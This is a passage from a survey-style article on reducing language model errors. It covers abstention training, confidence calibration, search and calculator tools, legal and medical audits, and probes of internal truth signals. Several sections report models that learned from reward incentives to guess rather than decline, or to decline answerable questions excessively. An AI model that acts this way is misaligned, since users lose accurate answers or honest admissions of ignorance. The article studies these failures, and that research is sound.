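| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% / 78.7% / 85.9% | 92.1% / 90.0% / 89.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 2.6% |

For the two larger models, this is the best evidence so far that learning to decline questions in one subject can carry over to others without making a model decline many answerable ones. On graduate-level science, the 4-billion-parameter model declined 72.5% of unanswerable questions, nearly three times its original rate. For the smallest model, just giving the instruction worked better than training.

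A control experiment makes the explanation fairly convincing. The researchers put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained a fresh copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on that version. This copy declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as the original model. Training on short, non-mathematical descriptions of underspecified situations raised that share to 76.7% on average.

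The training seems to change what a model does after it detects a problem with a question. The original 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning mentioned the problem in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases. The model then gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases, and training cut this to 4.5%.

That explanation also limits the method, which Li and Gu acknowledge won't help with a false fact that neither the model nor its teacher doubts. They also found that longer training made models decline to answer more of the difficult science questions that do have answers, perhaps because not knowing something resembles missing information. The study shows transfer between subjects within one kind of error, but it does not show that the models would make fewer entity-fact errors.

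### When declining does not carry over

Zhou and colleagues got much less encouraging results. A typical question in their training data, which comes with a long passage, is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had no husband in those years, but GPT-4o gave the name of the man she married in 1968. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on such questions and then tested them on questions that did not depend on time.

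One test was SQuAD, a reading test that included 1,531 questions whose answers were not in the passage. The trained models in this table learned from the easier set of time questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Share of refusals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, original | 1,266 | 1,047 | 55% |
| 1.5B, supervised | 1,052 | 665 | 61% |
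| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| 7B, original | 193 | 19 | 91% |
| 7B, supervised | 1,062 | 330 | 76% |

The original small model declined to answer almost indiscriminately, so its 1,266 correct refusals showed little skill. After reinforcement learning it almost never declined, and the count fell to 11. Supervised training lowered the small model's count and raised the larger model's, and both ended near 1,060. It may have taught the models roughly how often to decline more than when to decline.

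The reward may explain the collapse under reinforcement learning. Only 12.4% of the easy training questions were unanswerable, and a correct answer earned twice as much as a correct refusal. A model that couldn't tell which questions were unanswerable would average 0.124 points if it always declined. Ignoring partial credit, it would average 0.876 × 2*p* if it always answered, where *p* is the share of answerable questions it gets right. Answering therefore scores higher once *p* exceeds about 7%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the averages became 0.5 points for declining and *p* for answering. The model then declined every question, which scores higher if it can't tell the questions apart and *p* is below 50%.

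The share of unanswerable questions can't be the whole explanation, because 10% was enough for the larger models trained on competition mathematics. It was not enough for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in that study either, so size probably matters. Zhou and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their 7-billion-parameter model, so the effects of size and method are hard to separate. The tasks also differed. A model can spot a missing payphone rate by reading a short problem, but to spot a gap between two marriages it must compare dates scattered through a long passage. The payphone method also trained the student with a teacher that could already decline, whereas the small model here had to learn from its rewards when to decline.

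Even the 7-billion-parameter model's success was narrow. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, included 240 unanswerable questions. Supervised training raised the model's correct refusals on the test from 7 to 33, but it also raised refusals of answerable questions from 44 to 134.

### Discernment and silence

A rise in refusals shows that a model can distinguish the questions it should decline only if the rise is concentrated on those questions. To check this, researchers have to measure refusals on answerable questions from the same subjects as well, and ideally confirm that the two sets of questions look alike.

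In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) did this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. An archived copy of the game's wiki contains answers to 700 of them. The other 300 are about features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour. A search system gave each model five passages from the archived copy. Unlike an impossible sum, those 300 questions have answers, so this test is closer to asking a model about a birthday it never learned.

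Some models were already good at both parts of the test. Gemma 4 31B correctly declined 83.3% of the later questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues also tested three smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3%, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search had found the relevant passage for 91% of those questions, so missing passages can't explain most of the ones the model didn't attempt.

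Trust-Align still declined the later questions more often than the answerable ones, so it distinguished between them to some extent. But all three fine-tuned models, including Abstain-R1, made more correct refusals and attempted fewer answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved the models along the trade-off seen among ordinary models rather than improving on it. In contrast, giving models the five passages improved both measures. Across 40 model settings, average correct refusals rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and attempts at answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%.

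The scoring in this test is also stricter than in some others, because Thakur and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if it admits to missing information. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore give none. The real answer is four. A lenient grader might count this reply as a refusal, even though it makes a false claim about the game. The test's refusal rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates from studies that also count such denials.

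### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Because reasoning models often notice missing information and then carry on, rewarding them for stopping sooner might make them decline more. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested this on four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their reward is

0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

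where *a* is 1 for a right answer or a correct refusal and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and correctly declines after 20 sentences, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns 0.92. When no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero, so long reasoning on an ordinary problem costs nothing.

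The reward shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. Correct refusals rose by 14.7 or 17.5 points (the paper gives both figures), and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. But models rewarded only for right outcomes also learned to decline, and their reasoning stayed about as long as before. The table shows averages for the smaller models on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions.

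| Reward | Declined: subjective questions and false premises | Declined: other unanswerable questions | Right: answerable counterparts of the first group | Right: other answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original models) | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Right outcomes only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Right outcomes and efficient reasoning | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and both reward functions gave credit for declining them. That is a more likely cause of the extra refusals than shorter reasoning, since the models declined more often without the efficiency term. The efficiency term seems to have preserved accuracy on answerable questions. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning makes a model better at recognizing questions it can't answer.

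### Training models to state their confidence

A model that is unsure can answer and say how likely it is to be right, instead of declining. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer arithmetic problems and state a confidence that matched its actual success rate on each type of problem. After training on addition and subtraction, the model remained moderately well calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. This was early evidence that calibration can carry over to new problems, but the problems were all numerical.

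Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to factual questions and reasoning in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which introduced a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term disappears when the model reports its true chance of being right, and the first grows as its answers improve. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60%, but only 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

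The researchers trained some models on questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia and others on mathematics. Calibration improved on other tests too, including trivia and science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers worsened calibration on unfamiliar tests.

This is stronger evidence of a general skill than a high refusal rate on unanswerable questions would be. A model that became less confident about everything would be underconfident on questions it usually gets right, which would lower its calibration score. Calibration alone doesn't remove errors, though. A model that reports 40% confidence on every birthday and gets 40% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it still gets 60% wrong. Errors fall only if the model, or the software around it, declines to answer when the stated confidence is low.

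## Experiments that add search or a calculator

Search and calculators reduce errors by supplying a missing fact or calculation from outside the model. For the question about Darwin's age, a search engine can supply the two dates and a calculator can subtract 1809 from 1859. The model still has to work out that Darwin's February birthday comes before the November publication date.

Fine-tuning changes what a model has learned, but the simplest form of retrieval only adds passages to the prompt. If those passages were removed, the model would make the same errors as before.

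In the earlier example of a task that needs three facts and ten steps, perfect search would raise the chance of success from 31% to 60% without making any step more reliable.

### Models trained to search

Developers can also train a model to decide when to search and what to look for. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Search-R1*. The model reasons until it writes a query, a search engine inserts passages from Wikipedia, and the model continues, searching again if necessary. It earns a reward only if its final answer matches the reference answer. The training skips over the inserted passages, so the model learns to use them without learning to reproduce them.

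A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way, answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven factual tests. The same model scored 27.6% when trained with rewards for right answers but no search, and 30.4% when given one search per question without this training. Most of the gain therefore seems to need both the search engine and practice at using it. But the reward gives no credit for declining to answer, so the model has the same incentive to guess as it does on an ordinary benchmark.

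### The same model with and without search

The best recent comparison is *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In the first three subjects, the prompt told models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then opened the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or did not fully support it, even if the claim was true. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages, functions and arguments.

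The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 (with reasoning) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search clearly helped both models with research papers and medical guidelines. In law and programming, it helped only one of the two in each field. The two small rises could be due to chance, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming answers. The result in law may be weak partly because many of the questions require applying a rule rather than finding one. For example, one question asks whether a witness may testify that a defendant had announced plans to visit his mother in a distant city.

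### Real references that do not support the claim

A model can cite a real paper and still misreport it. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them, assuming both rates cover the same claims.

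| Model | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Neither error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed around four fifths of the bad references for both models. It had less effect on claims that misreported a real source, halving their share for Claude and hardly changing it for GPT-5.2. The judge counts a wrong year or page number as a bad reference, so some of the bad references were to real works. The judge is also less reliable at checking whether a source supports a claim, where it agreed with human annotators on 88% of claims, compared with 97% for references.

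Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear often online, while a paper's details may appear only in its full text. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that finds only a title or a summary still has to fill in the details. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic sources. This difference may explain why Claude's claims were better supported.

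*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports and found that deeper search made their cited claims less accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed stable. Someone who checked only whether the links worked would probably miss the decline.

Search also does not eliminate fabricated references. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, together invented 10.7%, but most of those invented addresses came from Google's agent. It cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15, while OpenAI's agent cited 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two.

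### Audits of medical and legal systems

Doctors and lawyers need sources that support the exact claim, but a model with search can cite real sources that don't. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models, four of which often cited web pages that did not exist. The fifth, GPT-4 with search, avoided this problem, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited. For example, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only another type.

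More recently, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were real. DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o 5 of 33. This is encouraging, but the reviewers did not test whether the references supported the advice. The systems also differ in many ways besides search.

In law, a real source can be on the right topic and still not justify a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a genuine federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The answer is too broad, because the rules allow more time in some cases, such as civil cases in which the United States is a party. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools of Westlaw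 and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases, often cited real cases that did not say what the answer claimed.

Recent audits suggest these failures are still common. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law and compared their answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

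| System | Accuracy | Share of listed laws found | Laws reported that were not on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 97 |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 181 |

Westlaw's tool reported many laws that were not in the government's survey, and the Lexis tool missed most of the laws that were. When asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had developed, keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references. Better retrieval can make a large difference, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information. They also raised STARA's accuracy to 92% by counting laws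 they found that the survey had missed, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial tools.

The effect of a search method also depends on the model that uses it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested four models with two search methods, one that looks for matching words and one that looks for similar meaning. With GPT-5, switching from matching words to similar meaning raised the share of answers containing at least one unsupported or contradicted claim from 20% to 36% on European data protection law, and from 8% to 22% on a national civil code. With Mixtral, an older open model, the same switch lowered the share on the civil code from 41% to 14%. The paper also reports contradicted claims separately from merely unsupported ones, but some of its rates for contradictions are higher than the totals that should include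 them.

Even with perfect retrieval, the model would still have to make a difficult judgement. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions, which it answered from a small set of relevant legal briefs. Problems appeared in 66% of its answers, including failing to address the details of the legal context.

### Whether documents make models decline less

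Ideally, retrieval supplies the answer when the documents contain it and makes the gap obvious when they do not. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval often fails to make the gap obvious. The paper calls documents sufficient if they contain enough information to give a plausible answer. A document that says Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

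Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined far fewer questions when given documents. Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. The models also answered more questions correctly with documents. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially if a question required combining several facts.

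Making a model decline whenever its documents are insufficient would lose many right answers, since the leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the documents, and sometimes the documents supplied a missing piece of information. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from whether the documents were sufficient and how confident the language model was. Declining the riskiest questions raised accuracy on the rest by 2–10%. Fine-tuning models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the fine-tuned models still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

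In a later test by Thakur and colleagues, which used questions about Minecraft, five retrieved passages made models much more likely to decline questions about features that the passages did not cover. Two differences between the studies help reconcile this result with the earlier ones. Every question in the earlier study had an answer, so refusals fell partly because the documents helped models answer some of the questions. The models in the Minecraft test also rarely admitted ignorance without documents, which left more room for improvement.

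Thakur and colleagues found that further searching undid some of the benefit. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer a question about a new creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after more searching it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Related passages that lack the key fact may lead models to substitute something familiar. The extra rounds also added a prompt asking whether the passages were sufficient to answer, which could have caused some of the drop.

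Across these results, retrieval can either help or hurt a model's handling of unanswerable questions. It can help when a few passages reveal that information is missing, and hurt when the model mistakes related material for an answer.

### When the source is wrong

Suppose a search returns a document that gives Darwin's birth year as 1819. A model that repeats 1819 is faithful to the document but wrong, because Darwin was born in 1809. Most people who ask about Darwin would prefer the correct year, even though giving it is unfaithful to the document. But if a student's essay makes the same mistake, a teacher who wants a summary of it needs to see 1819, because a silent correction would hide the mistake.

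In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such corrections. They replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones and asked models to summarise the altered texts. In one method, they added random noise to the numbers that a small language model uses to represent a name, then picked the word that matched the result most closely. In the other, they asked a language model for a plausible alternative, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

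With the noise method, GPT-4o restored the true name in 5.35% of cases, but its summaries left out 83% of the altered names. The table counts only names that appeared in the summary, whether altered or true, and shows how often the model had silently restored the true one.

| Model | Replacement by noise | Replacement by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 6% |
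| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 12% |

The more capable models corrected more names, presumably because they knew more of the true ones. The noise method may have produced less natural replacements, which would be easier to notice, so the second column is probably a better guide to ordinary factual mistakes in a document.

Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved these corrections. This suggests that much of the problem is a default that users can change. But the same instruction could make a model repeat a false date to someone who wanted the truth. Training a model to state true facts could in principle make it less faithful to false sources, which would be negative transfer. Comparing models of different sizes does not test this, because size affects much more than knowledge of facts.

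### Errors that remain when code does the arithmetic

Calculators separate two kinds of error more cleanly than search does. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short program for each word problem, then ran it to get the answer. OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% of grade-school problems this way, compared with 65.6% when it did the arithmetic in words. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, it solved 61.2% with programs and 23.1% in words. In 16 of 25 failures they examined on the larger numbers, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same as on the original problem. Most of those failures were therefore probably arithmetic slips, which the program prevented.

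A calculator cannot tell whether it has been given the right calculation. Suppose a jacket costs £60 after a 25% discount, and the question is what it cost before. If the original price is *x*, then

0.75*x* = 60

and *x* is £80. A model might reason instead that adding 25% reverses a 25% discount, and enter 60 × 1.25. The calculator correctly returns 75, but the answer is wrong, because 25% off £75 leaves £56.25. If the model had chosen the right equation and then worked out 60 ÷ 0.75 as 85, a calculator would have fixed the error.

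The model could still catch its mistake by using the calculator to work out 75 × 0.75, which gives 56.25, not 60. Better calculation can reduce invalid inferences in this way, but only if the model runs the check.

Models trained to use code still make many reasoning errors. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, trained models to alternate between written reasoning and programs, then classified a sample of their failures on competition mathematics. Faulty reasoning accounted for 38% and misread diagrams for 21%. Another 28% came from using tools badly or writing code that failed to run, errors that a model without tools could not make. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, models with a calculator also reached many right answers through faulty steps.

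Newer training methods can still produce large gains. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model when to run code. The model solved 67% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 40% for a version trained to reason only in text. Fewer arithmetic slips are unlikely to explain all of this gain. A program can also replace a chain of inferences with a long calculation, for example by trying thousands of possible answers where a person would have to deduce the right one.

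None of these experiments with code measured false statements about people or events. There is little reason to expect a calculator to reduce such errors, since it works with whatever quantities the model supplies.

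## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can check whether a false date and a wrong sum have a common cause by examining the numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. If a single internal signal marked both as false, training that gave the signal more influence over answers about dates might also reduce arithmetic errors.

### Probes and steering

At each token, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads this list and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. The usual kind multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

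*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

It then turns the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For example, with two numbers, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.1, *s* is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Researchers fit the weights using statements they already know to be true or false. Together the weights define a direction, and the further the network's activity lies along it, the higher the probability.

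*Steering* changes a model's internal activity instead of reading it. Researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activity at one layer while the model writes, then check whether its answers change. They can also set the output of part of the network to zero.

A probe that detects both false dates and wrong sums makes transfer plausible but doesn't prove it will happen. The network may contain the information without using it to produce its answers. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies falsehood, such as unusual wording. Even if the signal is real and the network uses it, training against false dates might work without changing that signal.

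### One truth signal or several

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find directions associated with true answers in Alpaca, an early chatbot. Steering along these directions raised Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%.

However, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA may not detect falsehood in general. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a probe for Llama 2 7B Chat. It correctly judged 82.3% of TruthfulQA answers but only 54.4% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The better of these probes scored 70.5% on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds of task (short factual questions, summaries, and completing a sentence or story). Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 64.8%,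 and using the probability it assigned to each answer scored 60.9%. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of datasets seems to have mattered much more than the number of examples from each.

Liu, Chen and colleagues take this as support for a universal boundary between truth and falsehood inside the model, but none of their eight test datasets was about arithmetic.

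Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and common sense. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics.

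When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset, most scores were still above 0.5. But the probes rarely beat a simple measure of how strongly the model favoured the words of its own answer. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that needed similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues also found some transfer from trivia to mathematics, which they could not explain.

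A model trained to abstain on questions about dates could learn to abstain whenever its confidence is low, including on sums, without having a common signal for truth. Such training would probably miss errors that the model makes consistently. On trivia, probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gave many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying those to which it usually gave the same wrong answer.

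The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Liu, Chen and colleagues showed models answers from datasets, and many of the wrong answers were written by GPT-4 or taken from multiple-choice tests. Orgad and colleagues tested the models' own answers. A model may represent a false statement differently when it reads the statement than when it produces it.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also tested models' own answers and found poor transfer. On Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on any of three general factual datasets worked on the other two, but transfer did not extend to biology questions or mathematics problems. Training on all the other datasets together did not solve the problem. The poor transfer to biology suggests that the divide is not simply between facts and reasoning.

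Azizian and colleagues also compared the directions of the probes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and most pairs scored below 0.5. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this measure is misleading because it gives equal weight to parts of the network's activity that hardly vary. They replace it with

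*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two directions and Σ records how much the activity varies and how its parts vary together. Take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure gives 91/109, or 0.83. The probes would usually agree, because the number on which they differ barely changes. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

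On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements) worked well on the other four. The same probes almost completely failed to detect when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specific truth signals. This fits the conflicting results better than either type of signal alone would. It also means that poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a common signal.

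### Where the common signal breaks down

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested factual statements and arithmetic together. The factual statements were about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The arithmetic had one, two or three operations, from 37 + 15 = 52 up to (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

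| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step sums | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | The same task | 0.82 |

The first row is the best evidence in these studies that one signal covers both arithmetic slips and entity-fact errors. The score rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. But the signal failed when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, even within arithmetic. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found, however, that probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" and, less well, by "or".

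Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model itself could judge the harder statements, and longer statements may be harder for a probe regardless of their content. A model that writes out its working has to judge only one step at a time, so the results on three-step sums may understate what is possible in practice.

They also found that, in some early layers, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. For example, it scored "Paris is not in Australia" as false. The probe seems to have learned something closer to whether a city and a country belong together than whether a statement is true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

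### Whether the signal affects answers

Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 short factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5% on average (0.05 in log odds), while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07 in log odds). Both effects are too small to change many answers.

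The general direction may have done worse because the researchers fitted it partly to cases where the model agreed with a user, which have little to do with factual recall. Still, a direction that detects many kinds of falsehood did not help reduce one of them, which weakens the case for transfer through a common signal.

### Separate mechanisms

Other researchers have traced particular kinds of error to particular parts of a network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of a film, city or sports player. Steering a chat model towards "known" made it invent facts about unfamiliar names, and steering it towards "unknown" made it decline questions about familiar ones. They had found these directions in versions of the models without chat training, so chat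 training probably used a distinction the network already contained.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The parts of the network that lead to "I don't know" are active by default, and recognising a name suppresses them. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It probably recognised his name and so did not decline, although it could not recall one of his papers. If so, false attributions and wrong birthdays can come from the same fault, and fixing it might reduce both.

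The same model adds numbers by a different mechanism, which doesn't depend on recognising a name. To add 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another computes that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. But the parts that add 6 and 9 are also active in other settings, such as when the model predicts a journal's publication year from its volume number. A fault in addition could therefore cause a wrong date in a reference.

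*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same text to separate two kinds of factual error. One model in each pair used attention, the usual way of combining information across a text, and the other used an alternative, a state-space model. When a passage contained a false statement about a familiar fact, the largest attention model repeated it in 650 of 666 tests, compared with 566 for its partner. On 200 obscure questions with no passage, each model gave three right answers. Copying a falsehood and failing to recall a fact therefore seem to depend on different parts of the design, although both models scored too low on recall for a small difference to show.

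### Shared causes of reasoning errors

Reasoning errors may have more in common with each other than with factual ones. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven tasks in which they could add steps without changing the method, such as multiplying longer numbers. Most failures occurred at a few kinds of position in the model's working. In one puzzle, the model had to track an on-or-off state through 50 actions, and 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. These wrong names are false premises that look like bad logic, as were the invented links in the graph-colouring puzzles.

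The researchers traced many of these errors to individual attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the text. Where a model went wrong, signals for the right answer were usually present too, but certain heads strengthened the wrong answer. Disabling one of these heads often restored the right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a shortlist of eight heads covered the main errors in five tasks that included word puzzles, arithmetic and code.

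Li, Li and colleagues then trained a small model on errors from those five tasks to choose which head to silence whenever the main model was uncertain. They tested it on two new tasks, counting objects and a coding problem, with four main models. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it rose from 52.0% to 56.0% on counting and from 41.1% to 46.0% on the coding problem. With only 100 questions per task, a single gain of this size is weak evidence, but the consistency of the gains suggests that different reasoning errors share causes.

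The study tested DoLa, a method designed to reduce factual errors by comparing the predictions of a network's early and late layers. DoLa raised average accuracy on the seven reasoning tasks from 41.7% to 42.6% for one model and lowered it for the other three, from 32.2% to 24.5% in the worst case. This is a rare direct measurement of how a factuality method affects reasoning, and it suggests negative transfer. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also included factual questions and confirmed that DoLa reduced factual errors in the same models.

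### Repairing a small part of the network

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, went further and retrained only the parts of a network that they linked to its errors. They collected problems that a model got wrong and had a larger model correct the steps in its answers with as few changes as possible. They then froze the weights and searched for a small set of units that, when silenced, made the corrected answers more likely without spoiling answers that were already right. They refined this set with reinforcement learning, then removed units that did not matter. Finally, they trained only the remaining units, about 1.5% of those searched, on the corrected answers.

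The choice of units mattered. In tests on single types of mathematical error, silencing the chosen set brought accuracy to 90–95%, while silencing equally large sets that started from a random choice never brought it above 30%.

The table shows scores before and after repair. The researchers carried out the mathematical and medical repairs separately, each starting from the original model.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, mathematical repair | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematical repair | Qwen3-8B, medical repair | Llama 3.1 8B, medical repair |
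| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80 → 91 | 73 → 77 | 80 → 86 | 73 → 72 |
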